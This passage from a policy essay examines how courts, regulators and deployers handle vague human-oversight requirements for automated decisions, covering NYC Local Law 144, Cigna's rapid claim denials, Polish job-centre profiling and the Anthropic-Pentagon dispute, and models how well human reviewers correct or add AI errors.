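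The most obvious weakness of leaving the threshold to courts is delay. The phrase "based solely on automated processing" was in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but the Court of Justice first interpreted it 28 years later, in *SCHUFA*. Few people sue over a refused loan, because a lawyer costs more than they could win, and many never learn that an automated system was involved. A company that faces many claims can also settle the ones it expects to lose, so courts never rule on them.

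One judgment can change the conduct of companies that were never in court. The *SCHUFA* judgment affected every credit agency in the EU at once. Regulators can also publish their own interpretation before courts rule, as the data protection authorities did before the GDPR applied. Collective actions help where a system has treated thousands of people in the same way. These methods work well for credit scoring, where the same dispute comes up constantly, but less well for an unusual hospital system, which the hospital may have replaced before the first ruling.

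But the wide reach of a judgment is a risk, because the first case may have odd facts or a poorly prepared defendant, and later courts will start from it. Uber lost partly because it explained its risk team badly, and a company with a similar team and better records might have won. Later judges can decline to follow such a case where the facts differ, and legislators can reverse it, but both take time. Even so, companies that dislike uncertainty may prefer an imperfect precedent to none.

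### Hindsight and the person who gets the blame

A judge sees a case only after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to think that a careful person would have prevented it. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) with a scenario in which a city had to decide whether to pay for a drawbridge operator as a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who had to decide beforehand, 24% thought the precaution was necessary, while 57% of those who were told that a flood had happened found the city's decision not to pay negligent.

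The participants were not judges, and courts know about the problem of hindsight. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The English Court of Appeal refused to blame the doctors, because doctors did not know in 1947 that this could happen. Htin thinks hindsight is a worse problem with AI, because engineers can often work out why a bolt broke but not why a neural network failed, which leaves judges with little except the outcome. A company can protect itself to some extent by recording beforehand which errors it expects and why it chose its level of review.

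People judging in hindsight can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The EDPS notes that US accident investigators found Uber's design had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

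She was plainly at fault. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber's safety arrangements depended on her doing it for hours. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers. If they override a risk score and a child is hurt, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow a biased score, people blame them for the bias.

Civil courts are better equipped to decide what is reasonable than the Arizona case suggests. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, and can be negligent itself if it gives them an impossible job. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. Htin also proposes holding responsible whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which will often be the developer. If a credit officer with under three minutes per file misses a forged payslip, a judge should ask whether a competent officer would have caught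 it in that time. If not, the lender is to blame. The officer could still lose her job, because a successful lawsuit against the lender doesn't protect her from being fired.

### Standards as evidence

Courts can look to recognised standards for good practice. If the lender followed one on human oversight, a judge can treat that as evidence of reasonable care without treating it as a complete defence. The Court of Justice allowed for something similar when it let Irish courts find building stone unfit even if it met a European standard.

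The classic reason for letting courts decide is that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Learned Hand gave this reason in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the tugs would have heard the forecast and avoided the storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway. His approach partly answers Edelman's finding that judges come to accept whatever procedures companies have adopted. A judge who follows Hand will ask what the lender's review achieved, even if every other lender reviews decisions the same way.

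Colorado's new law takes this approach to other legal duties, since complying with it is no defence to a claim under any other law. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin still expects businesses to use governance standards to show reasonable care. Htin would give standards more weight, with compliance with any widely recognised one counting as evidence of reasonable care unless the other side disproves it. He cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow such frameworks. His proposal would make outcomes easier to predict. But the European draft standard on risk management lets a provider choose its own acceptable error rate, and a judge can learn very little from proof of compliance with such a standard about whether the rate was reasonable.

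The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) shows how easily common practice can become the test. Companies must use a "commercially reasonable" method to check the identity of a consumer who requests a review. Under the draft, a company that uses the same method as most similar businesses has probably complied. That is sensible for identity checks such as passwords, but if a court or regulator reasoned the same way about human review, spending three minutes on each refusal would count as reasonable once most lenders allowed no more than that.

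## What deployers do when the wording is vague

The lender has to decide how many minutes its officers will spend on each file long before a court explains what "reasonable" or "appropriate" review means. It will compare the cost of each extra minute with the risk that somebody later finds the review too short. The usual reference for how firms make this choice is Craswell and Calfee's (1986) *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their 1985 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out the mathematics and found that a vague standard can lead a firm to take either too little care or too much.

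When the standard is vague, a firm may escape liability even after careless work, which weakens its reason to be careful. But extra care also improves its odds of escaping liability altogether, and that can be worth more to the firm than the harm the care prevents.

### Three review times

In an invented example, a lender can review each refusal for one, three or five minutes. Each minute costs the lender 1 unit, and longer reviews reduce the expected harm to applicants. If a court holds the lender liable, the lender pays for all the harm. Nobody knows exactly how long a review the court will require, but a longer one is more likely to be enough.

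| Minutes | Cost of review | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Chance of liability | Lender's expected cost | Lender's expected cost if enforcement is a fifth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 60% | 5.4 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 10% | 5.3 | 5.06 |

Three minutes is best overall, but the lender narrowly prefers five. Going from three minutes to five costs 2 and prevents only 1 of harm, but it cuts the lender's chance of liability from 60% to 10%. If enforcement is a fifth as likely, perhaps because few refused applicants ever complain, the lender chooses one minute.

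Calfee and Craswell expressed this balance in general terms. Let x be the risk a firm takes, B(x) its benefit from taking that risk, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the probability that a court finds the risk too high. The firm maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the socially best level of risk, x\*, the firm's gain from a little more risk is

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

When a standard is vague, a firm that takes more risk causes additional harm, some of which it expects not to pay for. It also becomes more likely to lose in court, which has an expected cost. If the harm it expects not to pay for is larger than that cost, the firm takes too much risk, and if it is smaller, the firm takes too little. The two don't generally cancel out, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

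The effect of vagueness also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a liable firm pays only for the extra harm caused by falling short of the standard, vagueness no longer gives it a reason to take too much care and can only lead it to take too little.

A clear rule doesn't fix weak enforcement. Suppose the law requires a three-minute review, but the authority catches only one violation in five. If each minute of review costs the lender 1 and the penalty is 8, a one-minute review has an expected cost of 1 + 8/5 = 2.6. Complying costs 3, so the lender breaks the rule.

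Clarity reduces the enforcement needed. With these figures, the lender obeys the clear rule once the authority catches more than 25% of violations. Under the vague standard, it moves from one minute to three only when enforcement reaches about 42% of its original level, and to five at about 95%. A vague standard can therefore produce the right result, but the authority would have to keep enforcement between those two levels without knowing what they were.

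Higher penalties work better with the clear rule. If the authority catches one violation in five and courts multiply damages by five, a lender facing the three-minute rule complies. Under the vague standard, the same multiplier leads the lender to spend five minutes again, which is more time than protecting the applicants justifies.

The example also explains how two similar lenders can choose very different times under the same word. One expects active enforcement and chooses five minutes, while the other expects little and chooses one. The second lender's applicants face expected harm of 8 per case instead of 3. If damages go to the people harmed, these applicants can expect to recover only 1.44 and bear the other 6.56 themselves, though they had no say in the lender's guess about enforcement.

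But different lines don't always mean the wording has failed. If the loans were so small that a wrong refusal did a tenth of the harm, the total costs would be 1.8, 3.4 and 5.3, and one minute would be best. A law that required three minutes for every loan would waste money on the small ones. An authority that finds one lender spending one minute and another five has to compare their loans before it can tell whether either is doing something wrong.

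Later theoretical work mostly supports clearer wording. *Probabilistic Compliance*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty falls. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find it unsurprising that large companies lobby for clarification and will even accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. But these predictions are about firms that calculate well, and a small lender may simply copy its competitors.

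### New York employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which regulates hiring software, is the closest thing to a field test of vague wording. It applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

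The city's rule defines "substantially". A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and interviews and references 30% each, is covered. An employer that gives the score 30% and the recruiter's impression 40% is not covered, even if the recruiter has the score in front of her and her impression nearly always agrees with it. Only the employer knows how it weighs the criteria, and it may never have written the weights down.

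In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had published an audit.

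Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool. Employers were reading the law differently. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with identical software can have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently.

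These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have sent its notices by email. The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders can count the firms that comply but can't identify the ones that don't, "null compliance." The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

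Employers also had reason to keep a bad audit private, because a rejected candidate could use it in a discrimination case. The law itself sets no maximum level of bias, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that it requires no particular action after a bad audit. The published audits contained 386 ratios comparing how often a tool favoured different groups, and only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that level and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. This looks more like selective publication than honest confusion about the word "substantially".

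The city did little to check whether employers complied. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. When the staff tested the city's telephone line with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

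The 32 companies had all published audits, so most of them had presumably accepted that the law covered them. Disagreement about "substantially" therefore can't easily explain why their audits had problems or why the city missed so many of those problems.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the city received very few complaints. This is weak evidence that candidates were content, because a candidate gets a notice only if the employer has decided that the law applies. Those whose employers wrongly claimed an exemption were therefore the least likely to know they had anything to complain about. The city told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding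 violations without relying on complaints.

### Denials at Cigna and profiles in Polish job centres

Some deployers barely review decisions even when the law plainly requires a person to be involved. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a large batch. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

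At 1.2 seconds a claim, Cigna's reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes a claim. People can disagree about whether a proper medical review takes two minutes or ten, but no ordinary reading of "review" covers 1.2 seconds. The saving in salaries explains why the company designed the process this way much better than vague wording does, though the wording may have given Cigna's lawyers an argument.

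Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system was simple sorting software for routine, low-cost claims, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that patients had already received the care before the review. That is a reasonable case for a light review of cheap tests, but a patient whose claim is denied after the test gets the bill. According to ProPublica, Cigna also predicted in a company document that only about 5% of patients would appeal denials for one type of test.

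Patients sued Cigna in California. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans. The ruling did not decide whether the doctors' reviews had been adequate.

In the Polish job centres that the European Data Protection Supervisor described, the deployer was the state. A computer system sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and the third group was eligible for the least. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained government data showing that advisers changed the computer's choice in fewer than one case in a hundred.

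A low override rate proves little by itself, because the system might have been right. But the advisers' workload and their managers' resistance to overrides make that explanation less convincing. Redefining "appropriate" would not have helped an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

An unemployed person placed in the wrong group could lose access to training or a subsidised job, while the job centre saved the time needed to review the case again. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis because a ministerial regulation had set rules that should have been in a statute. The government abolished profiling the following year.

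Interviews with people in industry also suggest that haste matters more than confusion. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), by McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, draws on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, while five mentioned confusion about what the AI Act would mean for them. Five thought fines were too low or not effective enough. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the participants came from the researchers' own networks and someone who didn't mention confusion may still have been confused.

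### Claims of human oversight made for show

A company can also keep a person in the process mainly so that it can say a human is involved. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it reassures people without specifying what the human does or whether it changes anything.

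The lender could truthfully advertise that "a trained officer approves every refusal" while its two officers approve refusals in batches of fifty. Applicants would reasonably take the claim to mean that somebody had read their file.

Deployers benefit from such claims because several laws apply only when humans are not sufficiently involved. One is the GDPR rule behind the Uber and Ola rulings. Wilson and colleagues give another example, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. New York's law has the same weakness, because an employer can avoid it by saying that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score.

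Relative standards make these claims harder to disprove, because an inspector has to find out what the reviewers do before she can say that their review isn't "meaningful". Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They argue mainly from how people use the phrase and don't estimate how many companies make empty claims, so the size of the problem is unknown. Companies still have an incentive to make such claims, and an authority could reduce it by requiring those that claim an exemption to hand over their review logs.

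### When the supplier and the user disagree

So far, deployers have chosen the amount of review and suppliers have accepted it. In 2026, a supplier tried to set a limit on its customer, the US military, which refused.

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the term was flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation.

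This flexibility is useful because some decisions allow much less time for human judgement than others. A ship's defences may have a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for a sailor to approve each shot, while officers planning an attack on a building may have days to check who is inside. Requiring a person to approve every shot would be sensible when attacking the building, but could prevent the ship from stopping the missile in time.

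Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In late February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

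Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides how Claude may be used, though not necessarily about the uses themselves. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted a fixed rule in the contract. With "any lawful use", the department would have applied its own directive, judged for itself what was appropriate, and been free to rewrite the directive later.

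Both positions have merit. Military commanders answer to an elected president and, unlike a software company, know the situation in which they will use a weapon. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). But the developer may know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, and the people those mistakes would kill have no say in the contract or the directive. A supplier is also normally free to decide what it sells, and the department could have bought from another company without declaring Anthropic a risk.

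The courts have split, partly because the government made two designations under two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August, a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with the company after calling it a danger (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that day that the company was weighing its options.

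Both rulings were about whether the government could exclude a supplier. They did not settle how much human judgement is appropriate before a weapon fires, so the department still decides what "appropriate" means. A supplier that wants a stricter limit now also risks losing its government business.

### How much of the problem is the wording?

The military dispute is the clearest case of a relative standard leaving a gap. Both sides had lawyers and technical knowledge, but the gap remained because the directive let the military decide the level of human judgement. Better enforcement of the directive would not have helped Anthropic, because the department would have been enforcing its own interpretation.

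The wording mattered less in New York than it first appears, because the city defined "substantially" in some detail but left each employer to apply the definition to facts that nobody else could see. An even more precise definition would have the same problem unless employers also had to register their tools or give reasons for claiming an exemption. If tools were registered, an inspector could see which ones had no audit and investigate.

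More precise wording would have changed little at Cigna or the Polish job centres without more staff time. A number does have an advantage, since a minimum of three minutes per claim would have made Cigna's practice plainly illegal. But somebody would still have had to check the logs, and Cigna would have had a strong reason to hope nobody did, because it could save nearly 15,000 hours of doctors' time in two months.

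None of these cases compares similar deployers under different wording, so none can show how much difference the wording alone makes. A proper test would follow lenders with similar loans and inspections in two places, one that required "appropriate" review and one that set a minimum review time, and record how long officers spent on each file.

New York may soon help show whether weak enforcement or vague wording is the bigger problem. Its enforcement agency has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the agency's priorities (WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)). If many more employers publish audits while the definition of "substantially" stays the same, weak enforcement was probably the bigger problem. If inspectors visit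 employers and mostly lose arguments about how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, the city will have to rewrite the definition.

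## Whether the effect of human intervention can be measured

A legislator could require credit officers to spend at least three minutes reviewing each loan refusal by an AI system, or to reverse at least 2% of the refusals. Either requirement makes sense only if officers who meet it leave fewer mistakes than the system would make alone. Officers correct some wrong refusals but also reverse some right ones, so an inspector who counts only the corrections will overestimate how much the officers help.

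### Corrected and added errors

Suppose a system produces N outputs and a share e of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs and spoils a share f of the right ones. The number of errors left is

N × [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f].

The first part counts the errors she misses and the second the errors she adds. Without her there would be N × e errors, so review helps only if

d/f > (1 − e)/e.

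In an invented example, the lender's system recommends 10,000 refusals and 4% of them are wrong. If nobody intervenes, 400 people who would have repaid don't get a loan. With e = 0.04, (1 − e)/e is 24, so a reviewer has to be more than 24 times as likely to change a wrong refusal as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected (d) | Right refusals spoiled (f) | Errors left | Override rate |
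|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 | – |
| A | 5% (20) | 0% (0) | 380 | 0.2% |
| B | 50% (200) | 1% (96) | 296 | 3.0% |
| C | 70% (280) | 5% (480) | 600 | 7.6% |

Reviewer C catches the most wrong refusals, but she also reverses so many of the 9,600 right ones that she leaves 200 more errors than the system would make alone. She has the highest override rate (the share of outputs that a reviewer changes), so an authority that set a minimum override rate would rank her first. An officer could also meet the minimum without reading anything. Reversing one refusal in 20 at random would give her an override rate of 5% and leave 860 errors.

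If the supplier improves the system so that only 1% of refusals are wrong, Reviewer B raises the number of errors from 100 to 149, even though she works exactly as before. She is 50 times as likely to change a wrong refusal as a right one. That was more than enough to reduce errors when 4% of refusals were wrong, but at 1% she would need to be more than 99 times as likely. A review requirement that used to help applicants can therefore do harm after an update, even though the officers are as good as they were.

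These figures weight all errors equally. If a wrongful refusal does w times as much harm as a loan to someone who can't repay it, review is worthwhile when d/f is greater than (1 − e)/(w × e). With the original 4% error rate, C is better than no reviewer once w is above about 1.7, and better than B once it is above 4.8. The lender may weight the errors the other way, since a default can cost it most of the loan, while a wrongful refusal costs it only the profit it would have made. If it counts a default as more than about twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, even B is worse than no reviewer. So the lender and its applicants could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which officer is best.

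### What experiments found before the current models

Measuring f is as important as measuring d, but audits can easily neglect it. If B spoiled 2% of the right refusals instead of 1%, she would leave 392 errors, only eight fewer than the 400 without her. To estimate an f of 1% to within half a percentage point, an auditor would need to watch officers handle about 1,500 refusals known to be right. An auditor who plants wrong refusals among the files to see how many the officers catch measures only d.

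Lawmakers have mostly required human review without such evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, and others stressed the need for human discretion. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. In later experiments, reviewers' results varied widely with the task and the design of the system, which supports a less sweeping conclusion.

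Some of the better results come from a 2023 experiment that Spichak (2024) describes in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments on 200 knee scans, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 pairs of readings, it led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and to abandon 132 right ones. Those 132 were almost half of the 290 mistakes they made when using the AI.

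The researchers' counts give rough values for d and f. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. Clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two thirds of those (d), and they rejected a right AI diagnosis less than 1% of the time (f). The ratio d/f was therefore about 100, and anything above 10 would have reduced errors. The clinicians made errors in 3.6% of readings, compared with 9% for the AI alone. This is a clear case of human review working, although it was a laboratory test with only one injury to look for.

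*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another 2023 experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%.

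On those figures, the inexperienced readers would have made errors on about 38% of the 40 mammograms, although only 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced readers would have done about as well as the suggestions alone. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the experiment is little guide to error rates in practice. It does show how far even experts will follow a system they have just seen perform well.

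One remedy is to hide the system's advice where it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented 55 of the 132 misleading cases and lost only 27 of the 833 corrections. But in a later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding advice helps when the human is more accurate than the system, and that showing all the advice is better when the system is more accurate. So a rule about what to hide, like a rule about how much to review, would need revising as systems improve.

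### People reviewing newer models

US courts order millions of people to pay debts each year because they didn't respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students checked such cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with links to the supporting passages. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about a quarter faster.

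For human oversight, the more important comparison is between the assisted students and the assistant alone. The students did better on six of the seven requirements and worse on one, with an average gain of about one percentage point. Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. It is also small compared with the disagreement among the annotators who decided the right answers. They agreed only 88% of the time on whether a debt was too old to sue over, so the researchers took a majority vote of three. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but made some of their own.

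The team also looked at how the real court had handled these cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, and in a sample of 92 requests the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In the experiment, students working without AI rejected 73% of cases with such defects. The gap is large, though it rests on small numbers. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, and presumably knew that someone would grade them. An authority that relies on a laboratory measurement of d could badly overestimate what reviewers will catch in routine work.

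Reviewers also tend to be least useful where the system most needs help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers made them more accurate on the questions the model got right but gave no significant benefit on those it got wrong. A lender that sends only borderline refusals to its officers is relying on them to do better than the people in this study.

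People can still get good results when they rarely override an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of two AI responses, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. With this help, they got 81.7% of the questions right. People working alone got slightly more than a third right, and someone who always knew which AI to pick would have got about three quarters. The people contributed mainly by choosing which answer to believe, so an inspector who counted only the times they rejected both responses would have missed most of their contribution.

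AI agents that carry out long tasks are harder to check because the reviewer sees a stream of intermediate steps. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents under a lead agent. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of all errors, many of them its own. The person also made mistakes, and once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk.

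But one of the human's catches was important. The human noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one type of structure, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they were collecting data. A detection rate of 12% counts that catch the same as catching a misread file name. With agents, an authority would have to weigh errors by their consequences before it could say whether 12% was poor.

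Some planners simply assume a value for d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food aid programme, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. Raising this rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the target with a combination of AI-guided and ordinary review from 24 to 27, so the plan seems robust within that range. Correcting a flagged error should be easier than finding one unaided, but some reviewers in the experiments above caught a fifth of the errors or fewer, far below the lowest rate tested.

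Researchers can measure the effect of intervention for a particular task, system and group of reviewers if they know the right answers, but they can't yet predict it well for a new combination. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on clinicians, notes that AI tools sometimes improve decisions and sometimes don't, and that it isn't always clear why. This is a reason not to write one review time or catch rate into law for every high-risk use. The problem is smaller in consumer lending, where many firms do similar work. An authority could pay for one good experiment and use the results for all of them, as long as it repeats the experiment when the systems change.

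### Conditions for effective oversight

If nobody can measure the effect of human intervention directly, an inspector can at least check whether reviewers are able to have one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines an effective overseer by four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor later used much the same four. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control fails if the job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive. The paper holds that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions.

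These conditions help explain why a reviewer catches so little. An officer with under three minutes per file has poor epistemic access. Seeing the score first can also draw her attention to evidence that fits it, so Sterz and colleagues discuss having reviewers form their own opinion before they see the output. A lender can make that change without waiting for an experiment.

The definition is deliberately vague about degree. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given context. Reviewer C might have full authority, plenty of time and good intentions, and the lender would still learn that her knowledge was insufficient only by counting the correct refusals she reversed. An inspector can use the conditions to reject a clearly inadequate arrangement, but can't use them to tell B from C.

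### The duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act is even less direct. Among other things, it requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and doubt that authorities can enforce it.

Awareness is a state of mind, so an authority has to infer it from what the officer does. A single decision won't prove that she was biased, because she may have agreed with the system for good reasons. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and ideally an experiment, which would be slow and expensive to run afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check the time stamps on decisions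 for signs of inattention.

An expert would also need to know which decisions were wrong. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider treats its system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. The employer may still think the selection was fair, and a court applying discrimination law doesn't have to accept either view. If the provider, employer and court can't agree that the output was wrong, nobody can show that the reviewer was biased when she accepted it.

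The duty also falls only on the provider, which designs the screen and writes the instructions. The deployer can reduce the bias too, because it decides the workload and the working environment, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26's requirement of "necessary" competence and support should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers also have to deal with the bias. Otherwise a provider could display a warning, the lender could give its officers 300 files a day, and both could say they had met their obligations.

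Some evidence suggests that awareness does little by itself. The knee researchers warned clinicians beforehand not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, but the clinicians were still misled. All 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards denied being misled. Spichak also describes a hiring experiment with 93 people, in which telling participants about the system's error rates and biases improved their choices, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision did not. *Check the box!*, the original paper on that experiment, found that how thoroughly people checked the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. Records of which documents an officer opened are therefore probably better evidence than a signed form confirming that she knows about automation bias.

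A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might also overcorrect by designing the screen to encourage doubt, which would raise both d and f. As systems become more accurate, the added errors would soon outnumber the corrections. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) report in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that rejecting good advice did more damage than accepting bad advice, but the Act mentions only the danger of overreliance.

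Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. Such a reference could be added to the existing clause on testing for automation bias in the draft European standard on human oversight. The proposal would let the threshold change with the evidence without a new law, but only if the evidence exists. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveys earlier reviews, found that they mostly recommended remedies without evaluating how well they worked, although some individual experiments do evaluate them. A company could therefore cite that literature in support of almost any training course.

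### Dignity, contestability and accountability

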